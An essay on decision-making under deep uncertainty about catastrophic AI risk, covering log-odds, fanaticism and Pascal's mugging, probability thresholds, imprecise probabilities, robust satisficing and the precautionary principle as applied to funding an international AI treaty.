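People find it hard to keep working on something they expect to fail, and some respond by persuading themselves that it will succeed. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought humanity's survival was practically unattainable, suggested that people aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant raising the log-odds of survival. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as changing one's goals, whereas hope changes one's beliefs. Survival either happens or does not, but a person can improve the log-odds somewhat, however bad they are.

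The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are

ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in the chance of success | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 33.3% to 50% | 16.7 | 0.69 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.04 |

Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent adds the same expected value as raising it from 50 to 51 percent, but the gain in log-odds is over 17 times as large. This makes log-odds a good measure of how much someone has achieved in a nearly hopeless situation, but a bad guide to where effort does the most good. By log-odds, doubling a chance of one in 100,000 is as great an achievement as raising a chance from a third to a half, though the second adds almost 17,000 times as much expected value. The same small gain in log-odds adds about 25 times as much expected value when the chance is 50 percent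 as when it is 1 percent. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he worked hardest when survival seemed closer to an even chance.

Probability and log-odds always rank sure gains from the same starting point the same way, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. They can rank gambles differently. Suppose a treaty has a 10 percent chance of success. A quiet diplomatic effort would raise it to 12 percent, while a confrontational campaign would either raise it to 20 percent or lower it to 5, with equal probability. The campaign gives the higher average probability, 12.5 percent. But diplomacy raises the log-odds by 0.2 nats and the campaign by only 0.03 on average, so someone who cared about average log-odds would choose diplomacy. That caution fits Yudkowsky's purpose, which was partly to discourage desperate schemes. He warned that people facing doom tend to assume that whatever would save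 them is true, then do the same at the next obstacle. After three assumptions with a 20 percent chance each, they are planning for a world with a 0.8 percent chance of being real.

Jeffrey Ladish found Yudkowsky's talk of dying demoralizing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and plays as if one will come. Ladish says the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the attitude differs.

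Playing to one's outs, or choosing what works best in the cases where success is possible, gives the same answer as maximizing expected value when the choice makes no difference in the other cases. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a political crisis in which a finished draft would raise a treaty's chance from 20 to 40 percent. Writing the draft now adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points to the treaty's overall chance, even if the draft is useless the other 90 percent of the time. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A in this spirit, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready.

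Readers of Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who thinks there is only one way may ruin the others. Suppose preparing for the crisis involved a scare campaign that lowered the treaty's chance by 3 percentage points whenever no crisis came. The expected loss would be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, which is more than the 2 points gained. Ladish also warns against betting on one clever scheme and says that people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs. With that warning, playing to one's outs is reasonable advice, but the calculation still has to include the cases where the crisis never comes.

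In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky rejects the assumption that failure is the default. He argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people working on the problem gain no more influence. He therefore wants a "playbook" instead of a plan, with four measures: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Partial success at any one of them would help, and greater success would help more, even if the others failed. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic, which is relevant to the AI company measure.

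Karnofsky's best example for governance is standards. A few companies might adopt a vague, voluntary rule against releasing systems with certain dangerous abilities. Although they could find ways around it, the rule would make carelessness more embarrassing and safety research more valuable. If it caught on, governments might later hire the people who had developed it and turn it into law. Karnofsky admits that standards could also slow down the careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

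The difference between a plan and a playbook is partly mathematical. If four steps must all succeed and each has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of overall success is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8 percent. Raising one step's chance to 40 percent adds only 0.27 points. If any one of the four would be enough, the overall chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent, and the same improvement adds 3.4 points. Karnofsky's measures fall between these extremes, since none is likely to be enough alone.

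A strict treaty is much closer to the first case, because all six of its links have to hold. People working on such a treaty should look for the weakest link they can strengthen. Raising a link's probability from 10 to 20 percent doubles the treaty's chance of success if the other links stay the same, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent increases that chance by only an eighth.

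## Whether very small chances should count in full

A 5 percent chance that a treaty succeeds is low but not tiny. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. The chance that one person's work decides the outcome is far smaller. For the 500 campaigners in the earlier example, it averaged 1 in 10,000.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) starts from a cautious 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction within 100 years, and supposes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut that risk by a hundredth. The $1 billion then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If every dollar has the same effect, a small donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion.

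Expected value reasoning counts very small chances in full. Philosophers disagree about whether that is still reasonable when the stakes are enormous.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In Pascal's mugging, a 2009 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to repay it by magic with a thousand quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days of life. If the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that this is true, paying has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so someone who maximizes expected value should pay. If the victim is more skeptical, the stranger can promise more, which works unless the victim's estimate of the probability falls as fast as the promise grows.

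*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) defends refusing to pay a stranger who promises a vast reward, without giving up ordinary decision theory. It argues that there could be many muggers, and that keeping the money also has tiny chances of leading to vast rewards, even though nobody has mentioned them. This works when the victim has no more evidence for the stranger's story than for its opposite. It is less useful as an argument against joining a treaty campaign, because people usually have some evidence that the work helps more than it hurts.

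*Introduction to expected value fanaticism* illustrates the drawback of counting very small chances in full. It describes a potion that kills almost everyone who drinks it, but has a one in a billion chance of giving a trillion years of happy life. The expected value is 1,000 years. If expected years are all that matters, someone with 50 good years left should drink it, even though they will almost certainly die.

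Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worth giving up for any nonzero chance of a finite good, however small the chance, if that finite good is large enough. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. There is no such limit if each additional good life adds the same value.

### Three unwelcome views

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than a 1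 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working.

The general proof follows the same steps. Start with any sure good. Suppose that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then there is a better option with a slightly lower probability, a better one after that, and so on down to any probability above zero. If A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last option is better than the sure good. So every theory has to accept at least one of three things:

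- A *reckless* theory gives up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slight fall in probability, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory denies that the series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Recklessness has strange results even for people willing to bet on long shots. The St. Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone maximizing expected value would therefore want to trade any prize they had just won for another try at the gamble. Reckless theories also tend to rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. A civilization that followed such a theory might spend nearly all its resources searching for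 infinite value, even if it was almost sure the search would fail.

Timidity can go beyond ordinary caution. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 in 99 percent of the cases where it works, and 999 in the rest. Each further change would multiply the larger number by ten and lower the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that prefers the original machine must reject at least one change that, if the machine works, very probably multiplies the lives saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer person.

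### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts recklessness. Wilkinson would even spend $2,000 on a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives rather than use it to save one person from death with certainty. Most people find this intuitively absurd, but Wilkinson notes that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

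One of Wilkinson's arguments addresses a critic who says that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives. If the critic doesn't say the same about a much smaller sure good, such as curing a headache, then they would gamble with a small good but refuse the same gamble when every value in it is multiplied by the same number, even though only the scale has changed. If the critic does say the same, then there are two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, such that curing a headache with the higher probability is at least as good as saving any number of lives with the lower one.

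Wilkinson's strongest argument relies only on stochastic dominance, a weak principle that people who reject expected value can accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose option A has a 1/2 chance of saving one life, while option B has a 1/3 chance of saving one and a 1/3 chance of saving two. B has the better chance of saving at least one (2/3 against 1/2) and of saving at least two (1/3 against 0), so B is better.

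Nobody knows how many good lives the universe contains beyond those the choice can affect, and the possible totals cover an enormous range. Saving one life for certain changes whether the total reaches a given level only if it would otherwise be exactly one short, which might have a one in a trillion chance. A one in a billion chance of adding a vast number of lives can bring the total up to that level whenever it would otherwise be short. If there is a 50 percent chance of that, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the level by 0.5 in a billion, or 500 times as much as saving the one life does. If the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level, it stochastically dominates saving the one life.

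This happens only if very high and very low totals are likely enough. In Wilkinson's example, the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thick tails. If the choice is between a sure gain of one life and a one in a billion chance of a large enough prize, the curve is wide enough when its middle half spans two billion lives.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that our actual uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the right shape for this argument. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's result covers many gambles with a chance of one in a billion or more, and probably many with much smaller chances. Someone could therefore reject both expected value and fanaticism and still have to accept many long shots. A person who cares only about the difference they make, and not about how much good the universe contains, can ignore the distant planets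 and avoid this conclusion.

Wilkinson uses the result to argue against rejecting fanaticism. Suppose the uncertainty is about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. A critic of fanaticism must prefer the gamble while uncertain, but knows that after years of archaeology they would prefer the sure good, or at least not prefer the gamble, whatever the archaeologists found. This is very odd, but Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, showed that stochastic dominance itself sometimes makes the better choice depend on events in distant places, so accepting fanaticism does not remove all such oddities. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that a version of the argument survives.

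### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that sensible men ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the rule, suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

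Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of bets, but a person would need to make about 690,000 independent one-in-a-million bets to have an even chance of winning at least once. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because many people are making such bets and the outcome for the world depends on all of them combined.

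A rule for ignoring very small probabilities is hard to state. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large number. If the highest prize is $998, there are 1,000 equally likely results and the average is $498.50. But someone who ignored every result with a probability below 1 in 100 would ignore all of them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighboring results before applying the threshold. Kosonen examines a version called tail discounting, which ranks the results from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, so the game keeps its value.

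Tail discounting still allows bets nearly as extreme as the ones it rules out. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough. Tail discounting can also lead people to waste money. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million and holds a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $100. If the ticket wins, they can swap the $100 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 million. They would swap, because 1 in 10,000 is above their threshold. But today their chance of winning the $10 million is 1 in 10 million, which they ignore, so they would pay a few cents now to stop themselves from swapping later.

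Another version ignores the possibility that one's own action makes the difference, if that is unlikely enough. This seems to fit a small donor to AI safety, but Kosonen shows that it can produce a circle. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, and a donor has three options:

| Option | Remaining risk | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
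| AI safety only | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed project | 4% | 1 |

AI safety is better than the malaria charity, because a 2-point cut in the risk is large enough to count. The malaria charity is better than the mixed project, because it saves one more life and the donor ignores the 1-point difference in risk. The mixed project is better than AI safety for the same reason. Each option therefore loses to another when the donor compares them in pairs.

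Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for using zero, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse to support any definite probability for something very improbable. That is a good reason to ignore the stranger's magic, but a weaker reason to ignore the donor's 1 in 10 billion, because that figure is a small share of a larger estimate. People can doubt that $1 billion would reduce the risk by a hundredth, but anyone who accepts this can't reasonably say that each of the 100,000 donations of $10,000 that make up the sum does nothing.

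### A thousand people with one chance in a million each

Suppose a thousand people each have an independent one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If they all ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody acts. Together they would have had a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. They have given up an expected 8 million lives. Kosonen describes a similar case in which many defense stations could each fire at an approaching asteroid. With three million stations at one in a million each, the chance of stopping it would be 95 percent, yet the rule would tell every operator to save the cost of firing.

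A defender of the threshold can apply it to the group's policy instead of each person's act. The group's one-in-a-thousand chance would then be large enough to count. Kosonen discusses several reasons for applying the threshold this way. The group may have a duty that each member shares, or a good rule may be one that would work well if everyone accepted it. A person's choice may also be evidence of what similar people will choose.

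Considering the group's combined chance of success also distinguishes ordinary collective effort from Pascal's mugging. If a billion people paid the stranger, their combined chance of a reward would hardly rise, because the stranger either can do magic or can't. Work on AI governance falls between the mugging and the asteroid. Different campaigners may persuade different officials, but they could all fail for the same reason, such as a president who will not negotiate. Adding up their separate chances would then overstate the group's chance of success.

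The group approach has its own problems. It implies that an operator with the only defense station should do nothing, but that one with the same chance and cost should fire if enough others have stations too. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. A treaty campaigner could count only other campaigners, or everyone who works on AI safety, including people not yet born. And a policy can be good for the group without the group needing another member. Maximizing expected value avoids these problems by counting each person's marginal probability in full, but it leads to fanaticism unless value is bounded.

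Voting is the most familiar case. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of voting is $3,000, but a voter who ignored chances below Condorcet's threshold would put it at zero. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out the usual projects for protecting the distant future without also ruling out voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors.

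Defenders of a threshold can answer the seatbelt objection well by judging a person's similar choices together, as Monton does. A 1 in 10 million risk on each trip becomes 1 in 200 over 50,000 trips. Defending voting this way requires grouping choices across people, which is harder to justify. Voting is also an imperfect model for treaty work, because election law specifies how votes add up, while nobody knows how many briefings or protests would change a government's position.

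### Which AI governance decisions depend on the answer

The table applies the three thresholds to the chance that a decision prevents a catastrophe. For the treaty rows, this is the chance of bringing about the treaty multiplied by the 47-point gain in safety that Lifland's figures imply.

| Decision | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
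|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments attempt a treaty with a 5% chance | 1 in 43 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| One of 500 campaigners works on it | 1 in 21,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| A funder spends $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| A donor gives $10,000 to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

A government deciding whether to attempt a treaty doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even a 1 percent chance of success would be well above every threshold discussed here. Critics who call such an attempt a Pascal's mugging are confusing the treaty's chance of success with the chance that one campaigner changes the outcome. The dispute also matters little to someone who has already decided to work on AI governance and is choosing between two projects. If both projects' chances are below the threshold, a rule that ignores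 such chances still needs a way to break the tie, and the natural way is to compare expected values.

The dispute matters most to individuals choosing between AI governance and a surer way to do good. In Kosonen's example, $10,000 given to a malaria charity saves 2.5 lives on average. The same amount given to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive, which averages only 0.8 lives. AI safety therefore does more expected good only if future people count as well and there are more than 25 billion of them, which Kosonen thinks likely if humanity can expect to last at least 265 more years. But the result also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the same donation saves an expected 80 people alive today. The donor can then favor AI safety without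 counting future people, but still has to count a 1 in 100 million chance.

Arguments that the size of the future justifies any sacrifice also depend on whether very small chances should count in full. Kokotajlo calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. Monton's threshold would not block that argument, since one in a quadrillion is twice the threshold.

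Safety rules can also fail if they apply a risk threshold to each act separately. Suppose a regulator exempts every AI training run with less than a one in a million risk of catastrophe. If companies carry out 10,000 runs just below that limit and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 1 percent. The regulator would also need to limit the combined risk.

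## Deciding without a single probability

Suppose a funder has read the forecasts and the history of past treaties and can say only that the chance of a strict deal lies between 3 and 30 percent. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. They often picture it as a committee in which each member holds one exact probability and nobody has the authority to choose among these probabilities.

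The funder can pay for treaty work, domestic safeguards, or some of each. The table uses invented figures for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on whether a strict deal proves achievable.

| Option | Deal achievable | Deal not achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty work only | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Domestic safeguards only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Doing both is never the best option in either column, because each half gets less money and attention. If *p* is the chance that a deal is achievable, the expected values are

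Treaty work only: 0.70p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.45p

Domestic safeguards only: 0.45

Both: 0.62p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.22p

By expected value, domestic safeguards alone are best when p is below about 23 percent, doing both is best between about 23 and 65 percent, and treaty work alone is best above about 65 percent. The first threshold is where 0.40 + 0.22p = 0.45, so p = 0.05 / 0.22. The second is where 0.25 + 0.45p = 0.40 + 0.22p, so p = 0.15 / 0.23.

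The funder can therefore rule out treaty work alone without settling on a probability. To choose between the other two options, the funder needs to know only whether the chance that a deal is achievable is above or below 23 percent. That threshold depends on the scores in the table. If doing both scored 0.44 instead of 0.40 when no deal is achievable, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent. The funder might learn more by finding out how much treaty work would take away from domestic safeguards than by trying to improve the forecast.

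### Rules that use no probabilities

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0.25 for treaty work, 0.45 for domestic safeguards and 0.40 for both, so domestic safeguards are the maximin choice.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. To find an option's regret, subtract its result from the best result in the same column:

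| Option | Regret if achievable | Regret if not achievable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty work only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Domestic safeguards only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Minimax regret picks both. Domestic safeguards come last, because they would waste the most if a deal turned out to be achievable.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule weights each option's best result by *a* and its worst by 1 − *a*. With *a* at zero, it is the same as maximin. With *a* at 0.5, treaty work scores 0.475, domestic safeguards 0.45 and both 0.51. In this table the scores follow the same formulas as the expected values, with *a* in place of *p*, so the rule switches from domestic safeguards to both at *a* = 0.23. But *p* is supposed to reflect evidence about treaties, whereas *a* measures the chooser's optimism, so two funders with the same evidence could choose differently.

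People who want to be cautious disagree about which of these rules is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. It would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 for treating the lake and −12 for leaving it alone, so maximin favors leaving it alone. Minimax regret favors treating it, because the largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for leaving it alone. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

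### Rules that use the whole range

The funder does know something about the chance of a deal, and none of these three rules uses it. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, which applies maximin to expected values. For each option, the funder finds the lowest expected value that any probability in the range would give, then chooses the option for which that number is highest. The lowest and highest values here come at the ends of the range:

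| Option | Expected value at 3% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty work only | 0.264 | 0.385 |
| Domestic safeguards only | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Both | 0.407 | 0.466 |

This rule also picks domestic safeguards. A version of Hurwicz's rule for ranges gives some weight to the highest expected value as well, but both would come out ahead only if the funder put at least 73 percent of the weight on that value.

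Many people avoid unknown probabilities. Offered a prize for guessing the color of a ball, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because red and black can't both be less than 50 percent likely in the second urn. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates this dislike from a second reason for pessimism, giving extra weight to bad results simply because they are bad. The difference matters to the funder because better forecasts would remove only the first reason.

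A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for some probability in the range. The funder could then choose domestic safeguards alone, which are best from 3 to 23 percent, or combine them with treaty work, which is best from 23 to 30 percent, but could not choose treaty work alone. A rule that required an option to be best for every probability in the range would forbid all three.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that the permissive rule lets one member of the imaginary committee authorize an option that all the others reject. They object similarly to maxmin expected utility because it lets the most pessimistic member decide. If new evidence raised the top of the funder's range from 30 percent to 90 percent, maxmin would still pick domestic safeguards, because the bottom would still be 3 percent.

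### What the rules ignore and what changes their answers

Ignoring probabilities is reasonable only when there is little to know about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on the scenario, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of being worth 15. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin as tempting when regulators cannot assign probabilities, as may be the case with AI, but also as having serious problems.

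Minimax regret has a similar flaw in the funder's case. It rules out domestic safeguards because of a 0.25 regret that would arise only if a deal were achievable, which the funder thinks is at most 30 percent likely. The funder could instead calculate regret from the expected values. The largest shortfall is then 0.016 for domestic safeguards, at a probability of 30 percent, and 0.043 for both, at 3 percent, so the rule now favors domestic safeguards. Defenders of such rules can reply that the rules are meant for cases with no evidence about probabilities, and that people with some evidence should use a range. That is a good reply, but anyone who uses a range then has to justify choosing it.

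Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes an all-out bid for a treaty, with a 0.85 chance of avoiding catastrophe if a deal is achievable and 0.10 if it isn't. It is never the best option anywhere in the funder's range. Yet it raises the best result in the first column from 0.70 to 0.85, and so changes everyone's regret:

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
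|---|---|---|
| Treaty work only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Domestic safeguards only | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| All-out bid | — | 0.35 |

The rule now picks only treaty work, so the funder would switch from both to treaty work because of a proposal that the rule rejects. This breaks a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha. Stewart (2025) explains in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that, under this condition, an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options disappear. Treaty work is acceptable while the all-out bid is on the list, but not after the bid is withdrawn.

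Maximin does not have this problem, but adding one scenario can reverse its result. Suppose we add a scenario in which domestic safeguards drive AI companies to countries that have none. The chance of avoiding catastrophe there is 0.25 with treaty work, 0.15 with domestic safeguards and 0.20 with both. Treaty work is now the maximin choice, even if the new scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Expected value also needs a list of scenarios, but adding an unlikely one hardly changes the result.

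For AI, nobody can be confident that the list is complete. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suspects that many people in AI safety have too narrow an idea of how AI could become an existential threat. Adding more pathways would complicate their models and could change what a worst-case rule recommends.

### Choosing what is good enough

Robust satisficing means deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it across the widest range of plausible futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as a standard for decisions in which trying to maximize value would be self-deception. Researchers at RAND recommend a similar rule for policy under deep uncertainty, along with computer methods for applying it.

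Suppose the funder considers an expected value of 0.42 good enough. Domestic safeguards reach it at every probability in the range. Doing both has an expected value of 0.40 + 0.22p, which reaches 0.42 when p is at least about 9 percent, or in 77 percent of the range. Treaty work alone never reaches it, so under this rule the funder should choose domestic safeguards. With a standard of 0.46, the funder should instead do both, because that option meets the standard in the top tenth of the range and domestic safeguards never do. With a standard of 0.40, domestic safeguards and doing both would tie. The rule doesn't specify how to choose the standard, and according to Mogensen and Thorstad, the researchers at RAND seem to leave that to the decision-maker.

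Mogensen and Thorstad defend the basic idea. A plan that is best according to someone's best guess of the probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, according to other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. It seems unwise to ignore those probabilities just because one has to guess. But they discuss two challenges to the rule.

One objection is that the method may rely on the kind of probability it was meant to avoid. To say that an option passes in 77 percent of the range, the funder has to give every part of the range equal weight. If that means each value is equally likely to be correct, the funder's overall probability is the average, 16.5 percent, and the funder could go back to maximizing expected value. The result also depends on the scale the funder chooses. If the funder measured the range in log-odds instead, the same option would pass in only 55 percent of it.

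Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the values is correct. On a common view of imprecise probability, none of them is, because incomplete evidence justifies only the range. The weights then measure how much of the committee supports an option, not how likely each member is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and note that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails when a planner counts possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

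The other challenge is to explain why an option should be good enough, rather than best, in as much of the range as possible. A rule called the domain criterion picks the option that is best in the largest share of the range. Domestic safeguards are best in 73 percent of the funder's range and funding both is best in the other 27 percent, so the rule picks domestic safeguards here too.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating each probability as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter names one favorite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax with subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the tax with subsidies, each may get 30 percent, and the tax alone wins with 40. In the funder's case, three nearly identical versions of domestic safeguards might each be best in about 24 percent of the range, and doing both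 would win with 27 percent. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from each other. Vote splitting matters because a planner can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

Approval voting avoids the problem only if the standard for approval stays fixed when the list of options changes. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as having little regret, which depends on the list. They argue that leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterward beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding split votes matters more. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it, so a catastrophe is not just a result much worse than the best one available.

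The fixed standard is a good answer to the objection about lists, but if a funder can raise the expected chance of survival from 0.42 to 0.45, it seems strange to decline because 0.42 is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad allow the funder to treat robust satisficing as a first test, then use other reasons to choose among the options that do equally well on it. They also admit that other voting methods might be better than approval voting. No one has a record of the rule's results over the very long periods for which its supporters recommend it.

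### Precaution when every option could end badly

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm even before scientists have established that it will happen. The 1992 Rio Declaration applied it to the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, counts AI's threat to humanity among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. It says such a threat could in theory require precautionary regulation, although opponents of regulation cite the same dispute as a reason to do nothing.

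The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the principle forbids everything. Every action carries some possible danger, and so does regulating it. The usual reply is that only severe dangers count, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes the reply more exact by limiting the principle to cases in which maximin is reasonable. His four conditions, which develop an idea of John Rawls's, are:

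1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is an everyday example. The fourth condition also answers part of the objection about lists of scenarios, because it rules out adding a far-fetched scenario to change the result.

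Racing to build superintelligence meets the third condition, since it could end in human extinction. The first is largely met too, because the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about that risk. The fourth is more disputed, but leaders of some of the companies building these systems take the threat seriously.

The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein thinks it limits Gardiner's principle to trivial cases, because real precautions are expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replies that even a very large cost may matter little compared with a catastrophe. If people could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for their luxuries, the price in dollars would hardly matter. A halt to AI might require people to give up more than luxuries, for example by delaying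 cures for diseases by decades. People who are ill now would not consider that a small loss, though they might still accept it to avoid extinction.

The bigger difficulty is that a halt may not guarantee any minimum outcome. If one country stops and another builds superintelligence, the result could still be extinction or domination by the other country. A joint halt could also fail through secret cheating. If both racing and halting could end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Limiting maximin to realistic threats doesn't help if extinction is a realistic threat either way.

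Stewart instead asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay a much better life for millions of people. In that framing, the worst case of slowing down is a serious loss short of extinction, so maximin clearly favors it. The two framings differ on whether a halt would hold. The precautionary case for a treaty therefore depends on verification and on keeping every capable country in it. The case for one country stopping alone is much weaker.

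Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise similar problems for climate policy. Rawls imagined one decision-maker choosing between two clearly defined options, but real governments face many choices and cannot fully describe the options, and precautions may carry catastrophic risks too. An elected government may also adopt a strict policy, lose power because of it, and be replaced by one that does nothing. An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that comparing the risks on each side is unavoidable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also challenges Gardiner, arguing that a collection of practices from navigation matches our intuitions about precaution better than his single principle.

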